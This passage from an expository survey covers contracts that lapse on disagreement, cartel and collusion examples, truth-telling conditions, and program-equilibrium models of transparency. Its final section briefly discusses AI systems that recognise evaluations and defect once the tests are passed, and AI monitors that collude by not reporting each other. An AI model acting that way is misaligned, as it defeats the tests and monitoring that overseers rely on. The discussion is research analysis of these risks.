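$$\tfrac38(144)+\tfrac58(64)=94$$

if its cost is 56. Both figures are lower than before, so the cartel can offer firm 1 less and still get it to join.

If firm 2 always revealed its exact cost, firm 1's profit from refusing would fall further, to 184.89, when firm 1's cost is 48, but it would rise from 94 to 94.22 when firm 1's cost is 56. Any pattern of revelations other than this partial one would give at least one of firm 1's two types a higher profit from refusing.

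Firm 1, however, should keep its cost private. If firm 2 has a cost of 52 and refuses, its profit is $(8-2\beta_1)^2$, where $\beta_1$ is the probability it assigns to firm 1 having the lower cost. If firm 1 reveals nothing, $\beta_1=0.5$ and the profit is 49. If firm 1 disclosed its cost, firm 2 would get 64 or 36, an average of 50. Here information helps the firm that receives it, as one would normally expect.

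The difference arises because firm 2's payoff is a convex function of beliefs and firm 1's is not. A function is convex if its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. When a payoff is convex, spreading the beliefs out can raise the average payoff but never lower it.

### Why more information can hurt

More information can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore it. Firm 1 lacks this protection, because firm 2 knows that firm 1 has seen the revelation and adjusts its own output.

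We can separate the two effects when firm 1's cost is 56. Suppose first that a low-cost firm 2 kept producing 9.14 units, as it would without the revelation. Firm 1 would produce 12 units after learning that firm 2's cost was 80, and about 8.34 after the other revelation. Adjusting its output to what it learns would raise firm 1's average profit from 94.37 to 97.50.

But a low-cost firm 2 knows that revealing its cost will lead firm 1 to cut output, so it produces 10 units instead of 9.14. Firm 1 responds by cutting its output further, to 8. Firm 1's average profit falls from 97.50 to 94, a loss of 3.5, which is more than the roughly 3.1 it gained from the information.

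Celik and Peters describe this as punishing a player by force-feeding information. The punishment is credible because each firm does what is best for itself after the disagreement. If firm 2 could commit to a punishing output in advance, the revelation would be unnecessary.

In this example, however, the effect is small, lowering firm 1's profit from refusing by 1.1% if its cost is 48 and by 0.4% if its cost is 56. The refusal beliefs matter more. If a refusal didn't change what anyone believed and nobody revealed anything, the firms would get the payoffs in the top row below.

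| Value of refusing | Firm 1, cost 48 | Firm 1, cost 56 | Firm 2, cost 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in beliefs | 196 | 100 | 64 |
| Rival concludes that the refuser's cost is high | 188.08 | 94.37 | 49 |
| Firm 2 also makes its partial revelation | 186 | 94 | 49 |

So most of the reduction comes from the assumption that a firm which refuses must have a high cost. Nothing in the model explains why a refusal should mean this. Celik and Peters mention two other assumptions that economists have used elsewhere. One is that an unexpected refusal leaves beliefs as they were. The other, known as ratifiability, allows people to suspect only those types that wouldn't lose by refusing.

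The same partial revelation by firm 2 would reduce firm 1's profit from refusing even without the harsh refusal beliefs. If a refusal left beliefs about firm 1 unchanged, that profit would still fall from 196 to 193.66 with the lower cost and from 100 to 99.16 with the higher one.

### The characterisation theorem

Celik and Peters prove that an outcome function is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcome of their game if and only if some refusal beliefs and some posterior system make it both individually rational and incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility must cover what players reveal in the first round as well as what they report in the second, so it is stricter than the condition a mechanism designer faces.

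Individual rationality is necessary because there are infinitely many possible lists, so whatever the others do, a player can find a list that is sure not to match theirs. Submitting it triggers the default game, which gives the player the payoff on the right side of the condition, so no equilibrium can give the player less.

The converse starts with an outcome function that passes both tests. All the players submit the same list, which prescribes the desired actions for each combination of revelations and types, and they make revelations with the frequencies that the posterior system requires. If someone submits a different list, the others adopt the refusal belief about that player, and everyone plays the equilibrium of the default game. Individual rationality ensures that no type gains by submitting a different list, and incentive compatibility ensures that none gains by submitting the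 agreed list and then misleading the others.

The theorem also covers equilibria in which some types refuse to agree. Suppose firm 2 always submitted a different list when its cost was 80, and the firms then played the default game. They could instead add this refusal to the common list as one more possible revelation, and have the list prescribe whatever they would have done after it. Every type could then submit the extended list, and the outcome would be the same. So in this model, the players never need to disagree to reach an outcome.

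### Three sets of outcomes

The theorem places contracts that lapse between two kinds of central designer, who differ in what they can do when a player refuses to take part. The first can order the participants to punish the refuser, as in Forges's theorem. The second has no control over anyone after a refusal, so the players return to the default game. This second designer offers only contracts that every type of every player will accept.

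| | What follows a refusal | Least that firm 1 must get, cost 48 | Least that firm 1 must get, cost 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who can punish | The other firm floods the market | 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocal contracts that lapse | The default game, after any revelations | 186 | 94 |
| Designer who cannot punish | The default game, with no revelations | 188.08 | 94.37 |

A designer who can punish can achieve every outcome that lapsing contracts can. If a player refuses to participate, the designer can order the others to act just as they would have after a disagreement and keep what they revealed from the refuser, who can then do no better than under lapsing contracts. Players who would be truthful in both rounds of contracting would also report truthfully to the designer. Lapsing contracts can't achieve everything the designer can, because the designer can also punish a refuser by flooding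 the market. According to Celik and Peters, the set of achievable outcomes is much smaller without enforced punishments.

Lapsing contracts can achieve everything that the designer who cannot punish can achieve, because the players can choose to reveal nothing. In the cartel example, they can achieve more. With suitable payments between the firms, there is an equilibrium that gives firm 1 exactly 186 or 94, depending on its cost. The designer can't give firm 1 less than 188.08 and 94.37, even with the harshest refusal beliefs.

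Revelations make no difference if each type's payoff in the default game is a convex function of its beliefs about the others, because information then only makes refusing more attractive. They also make no difference without private information. In the game where both firms have a unit cost of 50, a designer who cannot punish has to give each firm at least 100, as lapsing contracts do.

### Signalling by rejecting a contract

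The designer who cannot punish does worse partly because all types are required to accept. *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) had already shown that such a designer can sometimes do better by offering a contract that some types will reject. In that model, the players simultaneously accept or reject the contract, and it takes effect only if all of them accept. Everyone sees the answers, so a player's answer can reveal her type.

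Their example is the same market on a different scale. In the prices used here, firm 1's cost is known to be 56, and firm 2's is uncertain, either 52 or 80. The designer offers a contract under which firm 1 produces nothing and firm 2 produces 14 units and pays 44.44 to firm 1.

If firm 2's unit cost is 52, it accepts the contract and earns 196 before the payment and 151.56 after it. If it rejected the contract, firm 1 would assume its cost was high and produce 12 units, and firm 2 would earn 64. If firm 2's unit cost is 80, it rejects the contract, because it would have to sell 14 units at 66 each, below its cost. Firm 1 then has the market to itself and earns 144.

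Firm 1 therefore earns 44.44 or 144 with equal probability, an average of 94.22. It accepts because it can't earn more by refusing. If it refused, firm 2's answer would still reveal firm 2's cost, and firm 1 would earn the same 44.44 or 144 in the default game. But firm 1 would earn slightly more, 94.37, in the default game if it learned nothing about firm 2's cost.

To lower firm 1's payoff, the designer needs firm 2 to actually reject the contract some of the time. Suppose the contract instead covered the high-cost case, with firm 1 producing 12 units and firm 2 none if firm 2 reported a cost of 80. Both types of firm 2 would then accept, and firm 1 would learn nothing from their acceptance. Firm 1 could refuse the contract, play the default game with its original beliefs and earn 94.37.

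A different contract lowers firm 1's payoff to 94, the same as with partial revelation. It makes a high-cost firm 2 indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and firm 2 then accepts one time in four. No contract can push firm 1's payoff below 94 in this example. If firm 1 is already at least 80% sure that firm 2 has the low cost, rejections don't help lower firm 1's payoff, because its payoff is convex over that range of beliefs.

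All of this depends on punishments having to be credible. If the contract could order the firm that accepts to flood the market when the other refuses, the refusing firm would earn nothing, whatever it learned, and the designer would have no use for rejections.

Hiding the individual answers wouldn't remove the effect, because a player who accepted would still learn something from whether the contract came into force. Ordinary conversation before the default game isn't a perfect substitute, because talk doesn't directly affect payoffs, whereas a firm that accepts or rejects a contract to pass for another type bears the consequences. Celik and Peters suggest that real failures to agree may sometimes serve the parties' purposes in this way. They mention the failed merger of Microsoft and Yahoo and Ford's refusal to participate fully in the US government's rescue of the car industry, but they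 don't analyze either case.

Rejection does no harm in the example, because a firm with a cost of 80 wouldn't produce anything in a cartel either. In other cases, it wastes some of the gains from agreement. If firm 2's high cost were 60 instead of 80, both firms would produce after a rejection and earn a total of 115.56, when firm 1 producing alone could have earned 144. Players who reveal their information inside their contracts can tell each other the same things and still reach an agreement every time, so the later model supports outcomes that the earlier one cannot.

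## Truthful reporting and collusion under contracts that lapse

The revelations in Celik and Peters's contracts make refusal less attractive, but they also give players new opportunities to lie. All players see the revelations before they report their types to the mechanisms, so a player who has just learned something about a rival may gain from a lie that would not have helped before.

### Two conditions for truthfulness

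The agreed list can prescribe a different plan, with outcome function $\omega^\beta$, after each combination of revelations $\beta$. The average of these outcome functions over the revelations must equal the overall outcome function $\omega$.

Pre-revelation incentive compatibility concerns the choice of a revelation. If type $t_i$ sometimes submits the revelation $\beta_i$, it must not expect more from any other revelation $\beta_i'$ that player $i$ might make:

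$$E_{\beta_{-i}}E_{t_{-i}\mid\beta_{-i}}\bigl[u_i(\omega^{\beta_i,\beta_{-i}}(t),t)\bigr]\ \ge\ E_{\beta_{-i}}E_{t_{-i}\mid\beta_{-i}}\bigl[u_i(\omega^{\beta_i',\beta_{-i}}(t),t)\bigr].$$

A type that randomises between two revelations must therefore expect the same payoff from both.

Post-revelation incentive compatibility concerns the later report. After every $\beta$ that can occur, no type may gain by reporting another type $t_i'$:

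$$E_{t_{-i}\mid\beta_{-i}}\bigl[u_i(\omega^{\beta}(t_i,t_{-i}),t)\bigr]\ \ge\ E_{t_{-i}\mid\beta_{-i}}\bigl[u_i(\omega^{\beta}(t_i',t_{-i}),t)\bigr].$$

A mechanism designer who collects all the reports at once needs to satisfy only the interim condition, which compares telling the truth with lying before a player has learned anything about the others. Averaging the post-revelation condition over $\beta$ gives the interim condition, so any agreement that satisfies the post-revelation condition also satisfies the interim one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a lie that hurts a player on average can still help after a particular revelation. If nobody reveals anything, the pre-revelation condition imposes no constraint, and the post-revelation and interim conditions are the same.

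### A cartel in which one firm would lie

In the cartel with hidden costs, the two firms earn the most in total if the lower-cost firm produces its monopoly output and the other produces nothing. Celik and Peters add payments to this plan that always give firm 1 exactly what it would expect to earn by refusing, which is 186 if its cost is 48 and 94 if its cost is 56. A negative payment means firm 2 pays firm 1.

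| Cost of firm 1, firm 2 | Who produces | Profit on sales | Firm 1 pays firm 2 | Firm 1 gets | Firm 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 52 | Firm 1, 16 units | 256 | 70 | 186 | 70 |
| 48, 80 | Firm 1, 16 units | 256 | 70 | 186 | 70 |
| 56, 52 | Firm 2, 14 units | 196 | −94 | 94 | 102 |
| 56, 80 | Firm 1, 12 units | 144 | 50 | 94 | 50 |

Firm 2 also prefers the cartel to refusing. If its cost is 52, it averages 86 in the cartel and would get 49 by refusing; if its cost is 80, the figures are 60 and 0.

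Suppose firm 1's cost is 48 but it reports 56. If firm 2's cost is 52, firm 1 produces nothing and receives 94. If firm 2's cost is 80, firm 1 produces 12 units, sells them at 68 and pays firm 2 only 50, which leaves it with

$$(68-48)\times 12-50=190.$$

Before firm 1 learns anything, it expects 142 from the lie (the average of 94 and 190) and 186 from telling the truth, so the plan passes the interim test. But with probability 3/8, firm 2 reveals that its cost is certainly high. Firm 1 then knows that the lie will bring 190 and tells it, so the plan fails the post-revelation test.

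The firms can't drop the revelation, because firm 1 would then expect more than 186 or 94 from refusing. Lowering firm 1's payment alone wouldn't work either. Suppose a low-cost firm 1 paid 66 instead of 70 after firm 2 revealed a high cost. It would then get 190 whether it lied or told the truth. But a firm 2 with a cost of 80 would expect 58 after revealing its high cost and 60 after making the other revelation, so it would never reveal the high cost. This would violate the pre-revelation condition, and firm 2's revelations would no longer carry information.

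### Payments that average zero

Celik and Peters fix the plan by adding payments that depend on firm 2's revelation and firm 1's report. The table shows these added payments from firm 2 to firm 1.

| Firm 2's revelation | Probability | Firm 1 reports 48 | Firm 1 reports 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly high cost | 3/8 | +10.8 | −10.8 |
| Low cost with probability 0.8 | 5/8 | −6.48 | +6.48 |

For either type of firm 1, the extra payments average zero, since

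$$\tfrac38(10.8)-\tfrac58(6.48)=4.05-4.05=0.$$

Joining the cartel is therefore still worth 186 or 94. Firm 2 thinks firm 1's two costs are equally likely, so it expects an extra payment of zero whichever revelation it makes. A high-cost firm 2 remains indifferent between its two revelations and can keep randomising. Firm 1's payoffs become:

| Firm 2's revelation | Cost 48: truth | Cost 48: lie | Cost 56: truth | Cost 56: lie |
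|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly high cost | 196.80 | 179.20 | 83.20 | 68.80 |
| Low cost with probability 0.8 | 179.52 | 119.68 | 100.48 | 51.52 |

Firm 1 now does better by telling the truth in every case. The same is true for any payment from 2 to 18 after the first revelation, as long as the payment after the second is 60% as large.

The plan still relies on firm 1 being bound before it sees the revelation. If its cost is 56 and it learns that firm 2's cost is 80, it earns 83.20 from the cartel. If it could leave at that point, it would earn 144, because firm 2 would produce nothing anyway.

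### When such payments exist

Celik and Peters's Proposition 2 states that payments like these exist for any pattern of revelations, provided that the agreement passes the interim test and meets four further conditions:

- Private values: a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and the player's own type, but not on the other players' types. A firm cares how much its rival produces, and the rival's cost matters to it only for that reason.
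- Single crossing: for any two outcomes, the advantage of one over the other changes in only one direction as a player's type rises. For example, the higher a firm's cost, the less it gains from producing more. With only two types, this condition always holds.
- Transferable utility: the players can commit to paying each other, and a payment benefits the recipient by as much as it costs the payer.
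- Ex-post monotonicity: whatever the others' types are, a change in a player's own type moves the outcome in the expected direction. In the cartel, a firm must never produce more when its own cost is higher. Firm 1 passes, because a higher cost reduces its output from 16 to 0 if firm 2's cost is 52, and from 16 to 12 if firm 2's cost is 80.

The proof comes from Celik's *Sense and Suspense* (2013), which is about how a mechanism could bring out private information gradually, as the plot of *Sense and Sensibility* does. The cartel illustrates his method.

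Suppose firm 1 knew that firm 2's cost was 80. Under the original payments, telling the truth would change a low-cost firm 1's payoff by $186-190=-4$ and a high-cost firm 1's payoff by $94-58=36$. Extra payments that depend on firm 1's report can shift this advantage from one type to the other, but they can't change the total, which is 32. The total equals the difference between the two costs times the difference between the two outputs:

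$$(56-48)\times(16-12)=32.$$

Ex-post monotonicity ensures that this total is never negative, so payments can always divide it so that neither type has a reason to lie. Celik's formula divides it in proportion to what each type gains from honesty on average, before any revelations. Here those gains are 44 and 36, so the total of 32 splits into 17.6 and 14.4, which requires a payment of 10.8. If firm 1 knew that firm 2's cost was 52, the same formula would give −10.8. After the revelation "low cost with probability 0.8", the payment is the weighted average of the two, $0.8(-10.8)+0.2(10.8)=-6.48$.

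In this example the payments could depend on firm 2's final report instead of its revelation, with a payment of 10.8 if it reports 80 and −10.8 if it reports 52. But if firm 1 also revealed something about its cost, firm 2 would no longer expect these payments to cancel out, and it might misreport its own cost to get the better one. If the payment depends on the revelation, firm 2 can't change it with its final report.

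To see why monotonicity on average isn't enough, consider a different plan for firm 1, with invented numbers.

| | Firm 2's cost is 52 | Firm 2's cost is 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's output if its cost is 48** | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| **Firm 1's output if its cost is 56** | 0 | 12 | 6 |

On average, firm 1 produces less when its cost is higher, so suitable payments can make it truthful if nobody reveals anything. But if firm 2 reveals that its cost is 80, the total advantage of honesty is $8\times(4-12)=-64$, and no payments can make both types of firm 1 truthful. A vaguer revelation would cause no trouble as long as firm 1 still thought firm 2 had a low cost with probability at least 1/3, because firm 1's expected output then wouldn't rise with its own cost. The published version, *Implementation by Gradual Revelation* (Celik 2015), also gives a weaker form of monotonicity that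 accounts for what the players plan to reveal. This condition is necessary and sufficient if single crossing extends to lotteries over outcomes.

### Releasing information only after a refusal

Lying is a problem because firm 1 sees the revelation even when everyone agrees. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (Balzer and Schneider, 2022) avoids this by having the players store their information and release part of it only if someone refuses. For example, the parties to a lawsuit can instruct their attorneys to disclose certain facts only if the settlement fails.

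In the cartel, firm 2 could leave its partial revelation with a lawyer, who publishes it if firm 1 refuses to join. Refusing is still worth 186 or 94 to firm 1. If firm 1 joins, the lawyer publishes nothing, and firm 1 must report its cost without knowing firm 2's. The lie is then worth only 142, so the original payments of 70, 70, −94 and 50 work unchanged. Firm 2 has no reason to mislead its own lawyer, since it expects the information to stay private.

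Balzer and Schneider conclude that this method can support every outcome that Celik and Peters's contracts can, and more. It also removes the need for contracts that some types reject as a signal, because the stored information can reproduce whatever a player would have learned from those rejections.

The method assumes that a player who refuses can't commit to ignoring what the others publish. This seems reasonable, because if everyone expected her to ignore useful information, she would gain by looking at it. The method also makes a stronger assumption, that the release follows a rule fixed in advance. If the lawyer could decide what to publish after hearing firm 2's information, the announcement would be cheap talk, and the method might not work. However, Balzer and Schneider give conditions under which the players can wait to choose the rule until they know who has refused.

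### Collusion against a common principal

Celik and Peters apply their model to agents who deal with the same principal, such as bidders facing a seller or suppliers facing a government. The principal offers a grand contract, which sets the rules of the auction or the terms of supply. The agents may then sign a side contract about how to respond. If they fail to agree, each responds to the grand contract in its own interest, so the grand contract determines the default game they play. In a model with enforced punishments, a bidding ring could threaten to bid ruinously against anyone who stayed out. Such a model would overstate what colluding bidders can achieve if they wouldn't want to carry out the threat.

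In most earlier work on collusion, a third party writes the side contract to maximise the agents' total expected payoff, subject to the interim condition and to every type being willing to sign. Under these assumptions, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) proves a version of the collusion-proofness principle, which states that the principal loses nothing by considering only grand contracts that give the agents no reason to collude.

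Suppose, for example, that colluding bidders would respond to an auction by letting the one who values the object most buy it at the reserve price and paying the others to stay out. The seller could instead ask the bidders for their values and impose the same sale and payments. If some side contract could then make one type better off without hurting any other, it would also have been available in the original auction, and the third party would already have chosen it. The bidders therefore have nothing to gain by colluding against the new contract. This principle means that the principal doesn't have to predict how the agents would collude against every possible contract. But in the public-good problem that Laffont and Martimort study, the principal still has to accept a less efficient outcome than would be possible without collusion.

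The argument can fail if the agents negotiate with reciprocal contracts. They may need revelations to persuade everyone to sign, and the stricter truth-telling conditions then apply. Meeting those conditions can be wasteful. Suppose the firms in the cartel couldn't use the extra payments, and firm 1 had to get exactly 186 or 94 in every case. They could still prevent the lie by having firm 1 produce 11.5 units instead of 12 when it reports 56 and firm 2 reports 80. Firm 1 would pay 49.75 to firm 2 in that case, and would earn 186 by lying, no more than by telling the truth. But the cartel's profit would fall from 144 to 143.75.

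Suppose the principal uses a new grand contract to impose a wasteful outcome that the agents had reached with the help of revelations. An agent who refuses to collude now gets that outcome instead of the payoff from the old default game. The agents no longer need revelations to make refusing unattractive, so they only have to meet the interim condition. If the new contract allows a less wasteful outcome, they will agree on it, and the principal won't get the outcome it tried to impose.

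If the principal prefers the wasteful outcome, it should therefore keep the original grand contract and let the agents collude. Celik and Peters call this almost paradoxical, because when agents have more ways to collude, the principal can obtain outcomes that would be impossible if a third party organised the collusion. They argue only that this can happen, and don't construct a grand contract for which it does or estimate how much a principal might gain.

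Under the assumptions of Proposition 2, the principle holds again. The agents can use payments that average zero to ensure truthful reports at both stages, so they don't need to waste anything. If their best agreement under the interim condition is ex-post monotone, they can reach it, or a version with the same actions and expected payoffs. No other agreement that meets the interim condition could make one type better off without hurting another. The principal can therefore impose it directly without giving the agents a reason to collude. According to Celik and Peters, agreements that maximise the agents' total payoff are ex-post monotone in many standard applications, including competition between firms over quantities, private-value auctions and the provision of public goods.

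The principle therefore may not hold mainly when one of the assumptions fails, such as when agents can't pay each other or when bidders for an oil field have different information about how much oil it contains. Celik and Peters also assume that types are independent, so their result doesn't cover the correlated types in Laffont and Martimort's paper.

### What others conclude from a refusal

Few papers have built on this model directly. The bibliographic database EconPapers listed five citations of Celik and Peters in March 2025. Celik and Peters mention a 2011 working paper by the economist Charles Zheng, *Polarization in competitive bidding*, which used reciprocal contracts to study bidders who are short of cash and pool their funds in a consortium. Zheng's CV doesn't include it among his publications or working papers. His later research examines what the others will believe about a player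 who refuses, which matters a great deal in the cartel example.

Zheng (2019), in *Bidding collusion without passive updating*, considers two bidders in a first-price auction. Before the auction, a mediator proposes that one bidder pay the other. Earlier work assumed passive updating, meaning that a refusal doesn't change beliefs about the refuser. Zheng finds that collusion is possible for a wider range of value distributions if a refusal can change those beliefs. Likewise, firm 1 in the cartel will accept less if refusing would make it look like a high-cost firm.

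But a mediator can't easily make a player expect the unfavourable belief. Zheng (2019), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace*, therefore distinguishes two standards for a peace settlement. Two rivals contest a prize worth 1, and a mediator proposes a split. If either rejects it, they fight by choosing how much effort to exert. The one who exerts more wins, and both bear the cost of their effort, which is lower for a stronger player. Peace is implementable if some split is acceptable to every type of player given some shared expectation about what would follow a refusal. It is securable if some split is acceptable to every type whatever it expects to follow.

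The two standards can give different answers. Suppose each player is equally likely to have strength 1 or 4, and a unit of effort costs a player 1 divided by their strength. Zheng's formulas then give the following values of fighting for a strong player who refuses:

| What the opponent believes about the refuser | Value of fighting |
|---|---|
| Strength is 4 | 3/8 |
| Strength is 1 | 3/4 |

An opponent who thinks the refuser is weak never exerts more than 1 unit of effort. The strong player can match that effort and win, which leaves a payoff of 3/4 after subtracting 1/4 for the effort. Both players accept an even split (1/2 each) if they expect a refusal to make them look strong, so peace is implementable. But a strong player who expects a refusal to make them look weak will reject anything below 3/4, and the mediator can't give both players that much, so peace isn't securable. Zheng proves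 that peace is never securable if a player's lowest possible strength is far enough below the highest, however unlikely the low strength is.

Celik and Peters allow any belief about a player who refuses, so their standard corresponds to implementability. The cartel plan that gives firm 1 only 186 or 94 fails the stricter standard. If firm 1 has a cost of 48 and expects a refusal to convince firm 2 that its cost is low, refusing is worth about 201.6 to firm 1, even with firm 2's partial revelation.

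The firms could still form an efficient cartel that every type would join whatever it expected. Without any revelations, firm 1 could expect at most about 204.1 from refusing if its cost is 48, and 105.8 if its cost is 56. Firm 2 could expect at most 87.1 if its cost is 52, and nothing if its cost is 80. These maximums average about 198.5 for the two firms together. The cartel earns 213 on average, which is enough to give every type at least its maximum from refusing and still keep the reports truthful.

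## Hidden or breakable programs, and tests with language models

The contracts described so far rest on the assumptions that each can respond to the other player's contract and that a submitted contract determines its owner's action. Celik and Peters relax the second assumption by letting contracts lapse after a disagreement, but once the players agree, their contracts bind them completely. In practice, a company may keep its code secret, or show one program and run another.

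### Delegation that nobody can see

The economist Michael Katz asked in 1991 whether delegation can work as a commitment when the other side can't observe it. It can't in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing a program that the other player can't read doesn't influence that player's action. Both players therefore defect, as they would without programs.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which players benefit from delegating secretly, even though they could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives instructions or incentives, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

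The game between North and East shows how this is possible. East's threat to fight isn't credible, but suppose East can secretly order an agent to fight any encroachment, so that East has no decision to make after North moves. If North expects the order, it holds back, and East loses nothing by giving the order because there is no fight. Secret delegation adds no new Nash equilibrium outcome, but the outcome in which North holds back now also meets the stricter standard of subgame perfection.

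This equilibrium is fragile, because East would do just as well without the order as long as North still expected it. A small chance of discovery makes it more robust. Let $q$ be the probability that North learns whether East gave the order before North moves. If North holds back whenever it learns nothing, East gets 3 with the order and $3-2q$ without it, so East strictly prefers to give it. If North encroaches whenever it learns nothing, East gets $3q$ with the order and 1 without it. So when $q$ is above ⅓, East does better by giving the order whatever North does when uninformed, and North can work this out and hold back.

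### Strategies that show in conversation

In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010), each player picks a strategy, and then the two talk. The conversation reveals each player's strategy to the other with probability $p$ and otherwise reveals nothing. It never misleads either player, and neither can switch strategies afterwards.

Part of the motivation comes from a television game show in which two players talked for several minutes before deciding whether to share their winnings. If both cooperated, they split the money. If only one defected, that player took all of it, and if both defected, they got nothing. Players cooperated 42% of the time, and both cooperated in 21% of cases. If their choices had been independent, both would have cooperated in only 17.6%, so the players may have learned something about each other's intentions.

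In the model, a player can choose a strategy called "nice". A nice player cooperates after learning that the other player is also nice, and defects after learning anything else or nothing. With the payoffs used here, two nice players each get $1+2p$ on average. A player who switches to another strategy always faces defection and gets at most 1, so both players being nice is an equilibrium at every $p$. But they are certain to cooperate only if $p=1$.

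A more trusting player would cooperate unless they learned that the other player had chosen a different strategy. Two such players always cooperate and get 3. A player who defects against a trusting one gets 1 if discovered and 4 otherwise, for an average of $4-3p$. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when $p\ge\tfrac13$, so the players don't need to read each other reliably.

At $p=1$, Bachi and colleagues prove a folk theorem covering the same payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can reach. At $p=0$, nobody observes anything, so the players play the default game.

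### Programs that receive a belief

In that model, a player learns either everything or nothing. Real information is often vaguer: a company may know only which firm built another company's software, or how that software behaved in a few trials. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text.

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of programs that players may submit. A transparency map $\tau_i$ assigns a probability distribution over $\Sigma$ to each program the opponent might submit, and player $i$'s program receives this distribution as its input. If the players submit $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, player 1's program runs on $\tau_1(\pi_2)$ and player 2's on $\tau_2(\pi_1)$. If a map puts all the probability on the true program, the model is the same as Tennenholtz's. If it always returns the same distribution, the input reveals nothing about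 the opponent's program, and the player is in effect choosing an action.

Any Nash equilibrium of the default game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium under every transparency map, because the players can submit programs that ignore their input. Whether other outcomes become possible depends on what a player can hide. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program $\pi$, every belief $\mu$ that the program might receive and every action $x$, some program $\rho$ has two properties:

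- The opponent can't distinguish $\rho$ from $\pi$, so $\tau_{-i}(\rho)=\tau_{-i}(\pi)$.
- On input $\mu$, $\rho$ plays $x$.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the default game. Suppose the players end up with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in such an equilibrium, and let $x$ be a best reply to $a_2$ for player 1. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays $x$ but looks the same to player 2's program, which therefore still plays $a_2$. Since player 1 can't gain from this switch in equilibrium, $a_1$ must be a best reply to $a_2$. The same argument applies to player 2.

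The theorem means that information about a program helps only if it constrains what the program does. Suppose two companies test each other's programs on a fixed set of inputs before playing. If the real game has different inputs, a program can pass every test and then defect. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. Tests can deter such defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

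### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study cases between the two extremes, Duclaux and colleagues reused their eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, adding a caution level $\alpha$ to each so that it could work with beliefs. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least $\alpha$ to opponents it would cooperate with. With $\alpha=0.8$, for example, FairBot cooperates if it assigns such opponents a probability of at least 80%. It can now lose to a defector, because the proofs it finds are about programs the opponent might be, and the actual opponent may be a different one.

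The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the true opponent. One version measures resemblance by how often two programs take different actions against the eight members of the library, and the other by how much editing turns one program's code into the other's. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty that a signal drawn from the belief removes:

$$t=1-\frac{H(B\mid S)}{\log_2 N}.$$

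Here $B$ is the opponent's program, $S$ is the signal, $N$ is the number of programs, and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. With eight programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as $t$ increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at $t=0.47$. At $t=0.48$, when the signal removes about 1.4 of the three bits, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on code. With a caution level of 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

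These figures use the assumption about short proofs from the team's earlier analysis. With the opposite assumption, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

The thresholds also depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs. In both versions, the belief always gives the true opponent the highest probability, because no other program resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. A program that acted only on the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The eight programs can't do this, and players can't choose their own caution level. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows more cooperation in general.

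Their main concern is that cooperation may be unwelcome. If developers use one AI system to check another, both systems might do better by their own standards if neither reported the other. Their cooperation would then be collusion, and a designer would want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Promises that can be broken

Seeing another player's program also has little value if a different program may run. If players can swap programs freely and secretly, their deviations are undetectable, so the theorem above applies and the programs achieve nothing. The interesting cases are those where players can break a promise but face a penalty, perhaps a fine or a damaged reputation.

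Eilat and Neeman (2022) study such a cost in a game where one player sends information to another. When deception has no cost, the messages are cheap talk. As the cost rises, the game approaches one in which the sender can commit fully to how it will report.

The same reasoning applies to promises about actions. If the penalty for breaking a promise is $k$, a player keeps the promise whenever breaking it would gain them no more than $k$. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so two players who have promised to cooperate both do so if $k\ge1$. East also gains 1 by giving way instead of fighting, so its threat to fight is credible if $k\ge1$.

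The two firms with a unit cost of 50 show what happens between the extremes. Suppose firm 1 promises to produce $y$ units if firm 2 refuses a deal. If firm 2 doubts this and produces its usual 10 units, firm 1's best reply is also 10, and keeping its promise costs it $(y-10)^2$ in profit. It will therefore keep a promise of up to $10+\sqrt{k}$ units. Firm 2's best reply to that output earns it

$$\left(10-\tfrac12\sqrt{k}\right)^2.$$

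| Cost of breaking the promise | Output that firm 1 can credibly promise | Firm 2's profit if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 25 | 15 | 56.25 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 400 | 30 | 0 |

Firm 2's floor in the first row is the same as when contracts lapse, and its floor in the last row is the same as when punishments are enforced. At a cost of 100, firm 1 can already persuade firm 2 to accept the lopsided deal worth 200 and 25.

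Unlike the lapse rule, however, a low cost of breaking promises weakens the deal as well as the punishment. If the firms agree to produce 7½ units each, either can gain about 14 by secretly producing 11¼. If breaking the agreement costs less than that, this cartel collapses, though it would survive under the lapse rule.

*Communication and cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Bahel, Ball and Sarangi, 2022) studies players who dislike deceiving someone after sending a message of conditional cooperation. Each player knows their own dislike of lying but not the other player's. In the equilibrium with the most cooperation, players cooperate less often when the gain from lying or the loss from being deceived is larger.

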